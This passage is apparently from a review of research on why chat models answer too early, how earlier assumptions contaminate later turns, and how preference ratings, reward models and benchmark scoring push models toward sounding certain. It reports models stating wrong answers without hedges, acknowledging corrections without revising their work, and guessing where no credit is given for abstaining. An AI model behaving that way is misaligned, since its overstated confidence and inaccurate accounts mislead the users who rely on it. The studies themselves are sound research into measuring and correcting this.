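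The study also tested adding a final message that restated everything the user had revealed. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in ordinary piecemeal conversations, 76.6 with this recap, and 90.9 when it got all the pieces as a list in a fresh conversation. The recap and the list both put all the information in one recent message, so forgetting can't easily explain the difference of about 14 points between them. Something in the earlier turns was still lowering the score. The assistant's own answers are the likely cause, but the experiment doesn't prove that, since the user's earlier messages were there too.

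Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. In one example, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and makes the memo sound strategic and upbeat. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were written for a board. Lin and colleagues use the term "old-hypothesis contamination" for such traces of an interpretation that the user has already ruled out.

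In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash received writing, planning and coding tasks in which the same information arrived in different orders. Pro's success rate was 50.0 percent when the clarification came first and 42.8 percent when the ambiguous request came first. Flash's rate fell from 55.4 to 45.7 percent. Pro followed the user's explicit constraints equally often in both orders, at about 74 percent, so checking its responses against those constraints would not have revealed the decline.

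Contamination was worst in code, where it scored 0.256 on average against 0.125 in writing. This makes sense because a wrong assumption about what a program should do can end up in its data format, its functions and everything that calls them, while the tone of a paragraph is easier to change. Models also acknowledged corrections in 93.5 percent of coding conversations but revised their work in only 86.4 percent. In writing, they revised more often than they acknowledged corrections. An acknowledgment is therefore weak evidence that a model has revised its work, at least in code.

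If old assumptions cause the trouble, telling the model to discard them should help. Lin and colleagues tested this with an explicit rollback, which instructed the model to drop all earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero.

This only modestly supports the idea that models patch when they should rebuild. All the supplementary tests together used 200 trials, so the improvement in success comes from ten conversations at most. More importantly, the model still failed 72.5 percent of the time after contamination had disappeared, so most of those failures weren't caused by a trace of the old interpretation that the judge could detect. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models under test. Lin and colleagues describe the rollback test as a small check on the mechanism,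 not a general fix.

In long conversations, some assistants summarise earlier turns to save space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Lin and colleagues examined such summaries and found that 62.5 percent made an open ambiguity sound settled. An assistant can therefore come to treat a guess as fact even if it never commits to that guess in a reply.

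Asking models to keep track of several interpretations didn't solve the problem either. It produced the most contamination of any method, with an average score of 1.029, compared with 0.177 for the plain conversation history. Listing interpretations only helps if the model also removes the ones the user has ruled out.

### How newer models do

Most of the models in the snowball study date from 2024 and early 2025. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with simulated users who behave less predictably. Besides revealing details gradually, these users revise them (New York becomes Brooklyn) and switch to related tasks (finding a restaurant becomes booking a table). Each conversation ends with a problem from an existing benchmark, so the benchmark's original answer key still works.

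With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's score on school maths problems fell from 99 to 80.5 percent. Revealing information gradually didn't cause most of the drop. GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent when the user only revealed details bit by bit, 97 percent when the user only revised details, and 87.5 percent when the user only switched tasks.

In the earlier study, which drew on the same collection of maths problems, GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 when the pieces came one at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 90.2 to 64.3. These results aren't exactly comparable with those of Tack and colleagues, who held back details for only two later turns, which is easier than receiving every piece separately. But they scored only the final answer, which is stricter than stopping at the first correct attempt. On balance, newer models seem to cope much better with maths problems that arrive in pieces.

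The results for other tasks are less clear. With gradual details alone, GPT-5.5 fell from 80 to 76 percent on database queries, from 86 to 80 on software repairs, and from 65 to 46 on difficult web-style searches. There were only 50 to 100 problems of each kind, so the two smaller drops could be noise, though the drop in search is less likely to be.

Task switching seems to cause trouble partly because models lose track of what the user wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current aim after each turn, it was right 98 percent of the time with two gradual reveals, but only 82 percent with two task switches. On database queries after task switches, GPT-5.5 scored 65 percent. Having the system restate the user's exact current request at every turn raised the score to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it scored with a single message. As with GPT-4o's recap, old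 material in the conversation seems to interfere even when the current request is clear.

A low score in these conversations may reflect a failure to reach closure rather than an answer given too soon. GPT-5.1 scored 72 percent on software repairs in a single turn and zero when the user's aims kept changing. It used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through files, and rarely ran or edited any code.

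Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the piece-by-piece design to assistants that search a collection of documents before replying. The questions required facts from several documents, and the researchers ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6 Luna. Answer quality fell by 11.7 percent on average when the search used everything the user had said, and by 16.3 percent when it used only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47 percent.

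Some of this loss was unrelated to early answers. Search systems are sensitive to wording, and for some of them much of the loss came from rewriting one precise question as a set of conversational clues, even when all the clues arrived together. In other cases the search found the right documents, but the model failed to combine the facts. The drop is smaller than the original 39 percent, but this does not show progress, because the tasks are different and several of the models are old.

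### From right answers to open questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer: Jay needs five hours, the hidden animal is a penguin, and code either passes its tests or fails. Even the writing tasks in Lin and colleagues' study have one reading that the user intended. The snowball study deliberately excludes creative work and leaves open whether models get lost there too.

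The simulated user also has all the missing information and gives it when asked. The biochemist with the frozen enzyme is exploring and has no final piece of information to reveal, so an assistant can't use the finding that late answers score better to decide when to suggest an explanation to her.

The tendency of early answers to stick is more likely to carry over. Suppose the assistant proposes clumping as the cause, and the user later finds no clumps in the frozen samples. The assistant could agree that this rules out clumping and still suggest experiments that only make sense if clumps were the cause. Lin and colleagues' measure of contamination would suit a test of this, because researchers could check whether an explanation the user has ruled out keeps turning up in the assistant's later suggestions without knowing the right explanation.

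## Preference ratings given one reply at a time

One explanation for early answers is that raters usually give single-turn ratings, meaning that they judge a reply from the conversation so far, without seeing what it leads to. A clarifying question can then look like a failure to answer. The full argument has four premises:

1. Most preference data consists of single-turn ratings.
2. In these ratings, a complete answer beats a clarifying question or a partial exploration.
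3. The reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning amplifies it.
4. The resulting habit carries over from ambiguous factual questions to open-ended conversation.

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) and *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) both proposed the rater explanation as a conjecture. Neither team asked real raters to compare answers with questions, so much of the evidence comes from other work.

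### What raters see

Herlihy and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between two goals. Let θ be what the user wants, q the request, a the reply and C the whole conversation. Training on single-turn ratings favours replies with a high U(θ, q, a), the usefulness of one reply, while the user cares about U(θ, C), the usefulness of the conversation. If the assistant asks the biochemist whether both sets of samples came from one batch, the question has a low U(θ, q, a) because it tells her nothing about her enzyme. Its value comes from the next reply, which a single-turn rater never sees.

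Raters also have to guess θ. When a stranger's request is vague, a rater may assume what the stranger meant and then prefer the reply that makes the same assumption.

Researchers still collect ratings this way. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a request with two replies side by side and said which they would prefer to receive. The rater guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, penalise "too short answers missing important information". A one-line clarifying question contains none of the information the user asked for, so a rater could easily mark it down under this rule, or decide that the rule only covers answers. Herlihy and colleagues point out that many chatbots also let users rate a whole conversation.

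This matters only if users often leave out facts needed for a good answer. Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats. It labelled more than 23 percent (over 25 percent in the paper's conclusion) as critically underspecified, meaning that a good answer would be difficult without the missing facts. One user wanted parking near 72nd Street. Another wrote, "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." The researchers tested the classifier only on synthetic requests, so the percentage is a rough estimate.

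GPT-4 usually answered even the critically underspecified requests directly. In a separate test, simulated users asked for film recommendations without stating most of their requirements. Opening with a short question led to better recommendations by the next turn than answering straight away. This shows that answering directly can lead to worse results when users are willing to answer questions, but not why GPT-4 usually does so.

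### Labels that count the next turn

Zhang and colleagues tried changing the ratings to a double-turn scheme. Suppose a user asks about "football", which could mean either of two sports. One candidate reply picks a sport and answers, and the other asks which sport the user means. Each annotator replies to the clarifying question and sees the model's final answer before the candidates are compared. The candidate that gives the most annotators the answer they expected wins. A direct answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions.

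Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators in the experiment. They used real Google searches for which people had listed one or more acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. If a search could refer to two sports, a direct answer satisfies one of the two users, while a good question can satisfy both. Creating one user per answer gives rare readings as much weight as common ones. If 95 people in 100 meant the same sport, answering immediately might be best, but the simulation would still favour asking.

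They trained three small base models, first on example clarifying questions and then with DPO on pairs of questions. One version used an existing reward model, trained by other researchers on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, to pick the better question in each pair. Another used the double-turn outcome. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found.

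| Base model | Answers directly | Trained on example questions | Then single-turn reward model | Then double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels outperformed the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which Zhang and colleagues summarise as a 4 to 5 percent gain. A reward model trained on single-turn ratings therefore seems to be a poor way to choose which question to ask. But every candidate in this comparison was a question, so the result doesn't show that single-turn ratings favour answers over questions.

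A further experiment let the models choose between asking and answering. After supervised training, Llama 2 asked a question 12 percent of the time, Llama 3 40 percent and Gemma 43 percent. After double-turn training, the rates were 56, 57 and 61 percent, and F1 rose by 0.9 to 4.3 points. A model can therefore learn to ask from labels that take a reply's consequences into account. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on single-turn ratings of answers against questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model learns not to ask from single-turn labels. They also started from base models rather than from an assistant that already had the habit they were trying to explain.

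The size of the gain is also a little suspicious. On questions with only one accepted answer, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first, even though there was supposedly nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking helps models recover correct answers in general. Another possibility is that the simulated users gave hints. They knew the expected answer, and although the researchers threw out replies that contained it, a reply could still narrow the choice. (CollabLLM, a later training method, extends the idea of rewarding later outcomes to longer conversations.)

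### What real raters chose

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured raters' preferences more directly. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two replies in a pair, and had a language model describe each one. They then estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. Because they removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, the results mostly concern advice, opinions and similar conversation.

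The clearest support for the rater explanation comes from HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset from Anthropic. Giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a reply's win rate by 7 percentage points, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14. The evidence is less consistent in the other datasets, which include PRISM (focused on contentious topics), Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' replies), Reddit posts, and Tulu 3 (a mixture of preference data).

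| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving substantive advice | +3 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | -5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers immediately without clarifying questions | -3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Asks clarifying questions or gives caveats before answering | -4 |
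| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 |
| Reddit | Doesn't ask the user follow-up questions | -9 |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing or unclear | +4 |

The two HH-RLHF rows point in opposite directions, as do the two for Chatbot Arena. Some of the small effects are probably noise, since only 7 of the 22 features in the Chatbot Arena data significantly predicted raters' choices. The descriptions are approximate, because the language model wrote each one from just five pairs of replies. The 31 points for Reddit may reflect concise, direct advice as much as the absence of questions. The Tulu 3 result concerns requests that lack information, where asking seems to help slightly, whereas an average over all requests includes many where a question would just be annoying.

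Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues analysed 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024 in *Feedback Forensics* (2025). For each pair of replies, a language model judged which one showed a trait more, and the researchers compared these judgments with users' votes. Their measure runs from -1 to 1 and combines how strongly a trait predicts the vote with how often the replies differ in it. Confident statements scored 0.10, admitting limitations or uncertainty scored -0.05, and ending with a follow-up question scored -0.03.

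These correlations are weak, and a reply that ends with a question has often already given a full answer. Still, a small score can reflect a noticeable preference. If only one of the two replies ended with a question in 30 percent of pairs, a score of -0.03 would mean that the reply without the question won about 55 percent of those pairs.

People seem to like being asked a question when they experience what it leads to. In Zheng, Zheng and colleagues' *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. The half who answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, against 4.9 for the others, and felt that the assistant understood them better. This fits the idea that raters who see only one reply undervalue questions, but it doesn't test that idea directly,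 because nobody rated the questions without seeing the recommendations that followed.

The same experiment is a reason to be careful with ratings of later outcomes. Zheng and colleagues planted mistakes in some recommendations, such as a smart lock that would arrive after the user's deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 percent for the others, and spent less time reviewing what the assistant wrote. If developers asked such users for ratings after the recommendation, they could reward the assistant for asking questions that made a bad answer seem right.

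### How a small preference grows in training

Suppose raters choose a complete answer over a clarifying question 55 percent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two replies is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The effect of this gap on the trained model depends on β, the strength of the penalty for what *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls "drifting too far from the original model". With β = 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of answering rather than asking by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that gave the two replies equally often before training would then choose the answer about 88 percent of the time.

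Because the gap is itself the logarithm of the raters' odds, the calculation simplifies to:

odds after training = odds before training × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

β determines how much training exaggerates the majority preference. If the model starts from even odds, β = 1 reproduces the raters' 55 to 45 split, and β = 0.25 makes it 69 to 31. The 7-point effect in HH-RLHF corresponds to a split of roughly 53.5 to 46.5, which would become about 80 to 20 at β = 0.1.

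The result also depends on how often the model asked questions before preference training. Suppose the supervised model asks a question 5 percent of the time. If 55 percent of raters prefer the answer, training at β = 0.1 reduces questions to 0.7 percent. If 55 percent prefer the question, training raises them to only 28 percent. A model could therefore answer too often even though most raters wanted it to ask.

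Real training differs from this calculation in several ways, the most important being that the reward depends on the request. An overall 55 percent could come from raters preferring the answer 80 percent of the time on half of the requests and 30 percent of the time on the rest. At β = 0.1, the ideal model would almost always answer when raters usually preferred an answer and ask when they usually preferred a question. Amplification would then help, as long as the ratings reflect what users need and the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of request.

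It may not be able to. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, instead of learning to give a helpful answer where one is possible. (How reward models score hedges is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

Raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later and preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If each participant had a stable preference and reported it correctly with probability q each time, then q² + (1 - q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8. With that much noise, a true split of 58 to 42 would appear in the data as 55 to 45, though a low β can more than offset this dilution.

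Finally, developers stop training well before the model reaches the ideal solution, and the model can learn only from replies it produces. If it almost never writes a clarifying question, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward one. Developers may also rescale rewards, so β = 0.1 can mean different things in different training runs. The calculation shows that a slight preference could produce a strong habit, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

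### Explanations that don't need raters

A model might answer too soon because it imitates its training text. Articles, textbooks and forum answers usually reach a conclusion, and writers tend to leave out the questions they asked along the way. In conversation, too, people often guess what someone means instead of asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines dialogues in which one person tells another how to place blocks. When an instruction such as "the same thing" was ambiguous, the human builders usually went ahead without asking, while language models sometimes asked.

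But imitating people can't be the whole explanation. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, gave GPT-3.5 the beginnings of real conversations and compared its next message with what the person had written. In emotional support, people asked clarifying questions in 3.1 percent of messages and GPT-3.5 in none. In teaching, the figures were 3.8 percent for people and 0.6 percent for GPT-3.5. Human supporters asked follow-up questions, which invite the other person to say more, in 28 percent of messages, compared with 11 percent for GPT-3.5, but in teaching the model asked them about as often as people did.

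Supervised examples could explain some of the difference. Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistant asked any question in only 11.8 percent of the conversations in UltraChat, a dataset for supervised training. InstructGPT's examples probably contained few questions either. Zhang and colleagues' models show how much supervised training can matter, since they asked questions 12 to 43 percent of the time before any preference training. All three models learned from the same examples, so the variation among them must come from something else, probably the base models.

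Missing the ambiguity only partly explains why models answer early. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered it directly when asked to respond. Giving the models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. This pattern is consistent with a habit of answering, which any of the training stages could have produced.

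To separate the explanations, researchers could give the same underspecified requests to a base model, formatted as dialogues for it to continue, and to the version saved after each later training stage. If ordinary text is responsible for early answers, the base model should already answer most of the requests. If supervised training or preference training is responsible, early answers should become much more common after that stage. Training on tasks with checkable answers, which often comes last, could also increase them.

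A jump during preference training still wouldn't show that single-turn ratings caused it. To test that, researchers could train two copies of the same supervised model on the same pairs of replies, one using single-turn ratings and the other using ratings that people gave after seeing the next turn. A third copy, trained on a language model's single-turn ratings, would show whether it matters that the raters are human.

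Shaikh and colleagues ran part of this comparison. They gave Mistral 7B supervised training on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback, saving ten versions during each stage. They checked whether each version, in emotional-support conversations, asked questions and acknowledged what the person had said in the same places as the human supporter. Agreement with the human showed no trend during supervised training. During preference training it fell steadily for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments, with correlations between -0.70 and -0.89. Questions were also less common in the preferred replies in the preference data (13.8 percent) than in the rejected ones (18.4 percent).

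The preference explanation predicts this pattern, but UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, so they are weak evidence about human raters. Shaikh and colleagues did find a similar decline in Llama 7B models trained on human feedback, where these conversational moves became 7 percent less frequent with one training method and 12 percent with DPO.

In the Mistral experiment, the main decline was in agreement about when to ask questions. Follow-up questions dropped from 20 to 16 percent of messages, with overlapping margins of error. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent, a change too small to mean much, but one that doesn't suggest preference training removed them.

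The lack of a trend during supervised training is also weaker evidence than it seems. The first saved version had already completed a tenth of that training, and in the RLHF Book's exercise, a few hundred steps were enough to make a base model give concise answers and stop. If most of the change happened that early, the comparison would have missed it. Preference training began from the supervised version with the best agreement scores. Some of that version's lead was probably luck, so a small drop was likely anyway, but luck wouldn't explain a decline that continued across ten versions.

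Preference training probably contributes to the shortage of questions, at least in some models. It is still unclear how much of the shortage existed before that training.

### From factual questions to open-ended talk

There is little direct evidence that the habit carries over to exploration. Zhang and colleagues used factual questions with answers a few words long. Herlihy and colleagues used recommendations that they could score against a list of requirements. They acknowledge that more subjective goals may need a different approach.

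The emotional-support test comes closest, because Shaikh and colleagues trained the model on general-purpose preferences and then saw a change in a very different kind of conversation. But asking a distressed person to say more differs from keeping several explanations open, since a supporter can ask excellent follow-up questions while being quite sure what is wrong.

Raters also judge open-ended conversations, so if they consistently preferred closure there, training could teach it directly, without carry-over. The data from Movva and colleagues don't show a consistent preference. On Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, saying that the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances raised a reply's win rate by only 1 point. On Chatbot Arena, offering options instead of a single polished output made no difference. Giving definitive answers raised the win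 rate by 8 points on Reddit, but giving definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points on PRISM, where raters often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion.

The evidence that raters prefer a complete answer to a partial exploration is weaker than the evidence that they prefer it to a bare question. This makes sense because a reply that compares three explanations for the biochemist's result helps her immediately, while a question about batches helps only later. Raters who can't see the next turn have less reason to mark down the first reply than the second.

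Developers could test carry-over directly by training a model on double-turn labels for factual questions only, then trying it on conversations like the biochemist's. If answering early is one general habit, a model that has learned to ask which sport "football" means should also be less likely to drop the batch and the dye as possible explanations. If it drops them as often as before, developers would need preference data from exploratory conversations.

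## Rewards and the honest expression of uncertainty

An assistant can answer at the right moment and still close a question by sounding surer than it should. Raters may encourage this by preferring replies without hedges, and tests may encourage it by giving no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the best policy. These two rewards need different remedies, because the tests would encourage guessing even if no human rated the replies.

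### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose an assistant answers 50 trivia questions with 70 percent confidence in each answer, and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a user who trusts them all will be wrong 30 percent of the time. DeVilling (2025) uses this example in *The Polite Liar* to argue that a well-calibrated model can still mislead people through its wording.

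Internal confidence is the confidence implied by the model's own probabilities. Researchers can read it from the probability the model gives each option in a multiple-choice question, or estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Expressed confidence is the confidence stated in the reply, as a number or in words such as "probably". Perceived confidence is how confident the reply seems to a reader, and it can be high even when the reply doesn't mention confidence.

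Training can change a model's internal confidence as well as what the model says. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared training stages in four families of small open models. Overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after supervised training. This result doesn't show that human raters caused the increase, because models wrote or judged most of the preference data for at least one of the families, Olmo 3.

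Some of this may be the same amplification that can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. If so, the information about uncertainty isn't necessarily lost. Moon cites earlier work in which RLHF models looked miscalibrated until researchers adjusted the temperature, a single setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

The confidence a model expresses follows its internal confidence only loosely. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it always used the word at about the same level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. They calculated each model's average internal confidence when it used a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence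 when it used the phrase on other questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models did seem to rank phrases consistently, but mainly because "no hedge" counted as one of the phrases. Qwen3-32B's rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. So it means something that the model hedged, but the choice between "perhaps" and "I think" means much less. (These are comparisons with the model's consistency across repeated answers, not with the truth. A model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident.)

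### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the origin of this gap in models available in 2023. They asked base models and their RLHF versions to answer questions and indicate how certain they were. Base models hedged more often than they expressed strong certainty, and RLHF models did the reverse. In the GPT-3 family, a version with only supervised training still behaved like the base model, which suggests that the reversal came from the preference stage. The Llama 2 comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages, because its trained versions had gone through both.

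They then used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score short replies about capital cities. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, statements of strong certainty 0.82, and hedges -1.86. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5.89 between a plain statement and a hedge predicts that 997 in 1,000 raters would choose the plain statement.

In the datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so raters rejected about 53 percent of the hedged texts. The reward model therefore seems to have learned to penalize hedges much more heavily than the raters did, although part of the difference may come from testing the model on very short replies.

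Raters didn't favour strong certainty either. Phrases like "I'm certain" appeared in 2.95 percent of rejected texts and 2.72 percent of chosen ones, so raters rejected about 52 percent of the texts containing them. In direct comparisons, they chose texts that didn't mention confidence slightly more often than texts that expressed either certainty or uncertainty. The common claim that raters reward confident language is therefore not quite right.

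Readers seem to treat plain statements as certain rather than neutral. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals, each with the beginning of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". Participants could rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on plain statements about 90 percent of the time, nearly as often as on statements of strong certainty, and looked up about 90 percent of the hedged answers. The wording that scored best with the reward model was also wording that readers took as certain, so an assistant can close a question without claiming to be sure.

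This was a small study of trivia that participants were unlikely to know, but the biochemist with the frozen enzyme samples knows her field and might well question an assistant that told her, without qualification, "it was clumping".

Further experiments gave participants 50 questions and told them whether each answer was right. When Marvin's wording was accurate throughout, participants made the right decision 97 percent of the time. In another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strong certainty during the first 20 questions. Participants were right 76 percent of the time during those questions and only 86 percent afterwards, even though Marvin's wording was accurate again. When Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers, participants did worse at first, at 66 percent, but then recovered to 98 percent.

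### The same answer with and without a hedge

Hedged replies may lose in the preference data because their answers are worse, not because raters dislike hedging. Among the replies that Zhou and colleagues collected from models, 53 percent of those expressing strong certainty were correct, compared with 32 percent of those with hedges. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject more hedged replies. To separate the effect of hedging from the effect of accuracy, researchers have to hold the answer fixed and change only the wording.

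In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models and added a line stating either high confidence (7 to 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). When two copies of a reply differed only in this line, reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the reply and low confidence would have been more appropriate. Models trained with RLHF also gave mostly high numbers when asked for their confidence, while their supervised versions gave a wider range.

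Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The other removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the reply, and adjusts that score r according to how it compares with a running average m of recent scores. For a stated confidence s between 0 and 1, the final reward is

r + 2(r - m)(s - 0.5)

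Suppose the average is 1.0 and a reply scores 0.5. If the assistant states 90 percent confidence, the reward falls to 0.1. If it states 10 percent, the reward rises to 0.9. For a reply that scores 1.5, high confidence brings the larger reward. Both methods improved calibration without a general loss of accuracy. But neither method uses the correct answers, so the raters or the reward model still determine which replies count as good. If the reward model gives a fluent mistake an above-average score, this formula rewards the assistant for being confident about it.

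Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the older OpenAssistant model and one that led a major leaderboard. In their ideal ranking, a direct correct answer scores at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong answer. To test whether the models followed this ranking, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

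All five models preferred wrong answers stated without a hedge to the same answers with one. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. These results are stronger evidence than the preference data because only the hedge changed.

Even the ideal ranking of the four scores wouldn't guarantee honest hedging, because the distances between them also matter. The assistant has to choose its wording before it finds out whether it is right. Let g be the reward it gains by hedging a wrong answer and c the reward it loses by hedging a correct one. Hedging increases the average reward only when the probability of being right is below g/(g + c). If g and c are equal, the assistant gets more reward on average by sounding certain whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. To encourage hedging whenever it is less than 90 percent sure,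 g has to be nine times c.

Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, the model represents a reply as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. They calculate the average position of hedged answers and of direct answers. The line from one average to the other gives a direction, p, that mostly captures hedging. They then subtract the part of each representation h that lies along this direction:

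corrected h = h - α(p · h)p

Here p has length 1, p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. In two dimensions, for example, if p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), a full correction with α = 1 gives (0, 4). The reward model then scores the reply with most of the information about hedging removed.

The correction reduced the bias in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent. As a side effect, the reward models now preferred hedged answers when they couldn't pick out the correct answer without any hedges, but still preferred direct answers when they could. The penalty on hedges had apparently been hiding a signal of the reward models' uncertainty.

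A harder test used the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high", and the researchers removed separate directions for the three labels. The table shows the correlation between the label each reward model preferred for the correct answer and whether the model could pick out that answer. A higher correlation is better.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
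| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full correction helped the Qwen models but hurt the two larger Llama models, whose preferences about confidence already contained useful information. Developers would therefore need to tune the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues used only questions with checkable answers. They also didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores, so it isn't clear how much the correction would change an assistant's wording.

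### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues describe a pressure to guess that comes from how tests are scored rather than from taste in wording. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the probability that an answer is right, guessing earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never has a lower expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

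They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 - t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t) = (p - t)/(1 - t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) The idea of answering only above a certain confidence is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues propose building it into the main benchmarks and telling the model the threshold.

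OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, shows how much the scoring matters. It gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show each model's score per 100 questions with the penalties applied.

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
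| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | 22 | -4 | -56 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | 24 | -51 | -201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, despite making almost three times as many errors. With any substantial penalty for errors, it scores much lower. Under either penalty, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. However, the prompts did not mention a penalty, and the models might have answered fewer questions if the prompts had mentioned one.

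Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a reply rated fair that contains made-up facts. A clarifying question also earns no credit, so this scoring could encourage models to answer early as well as to guess.

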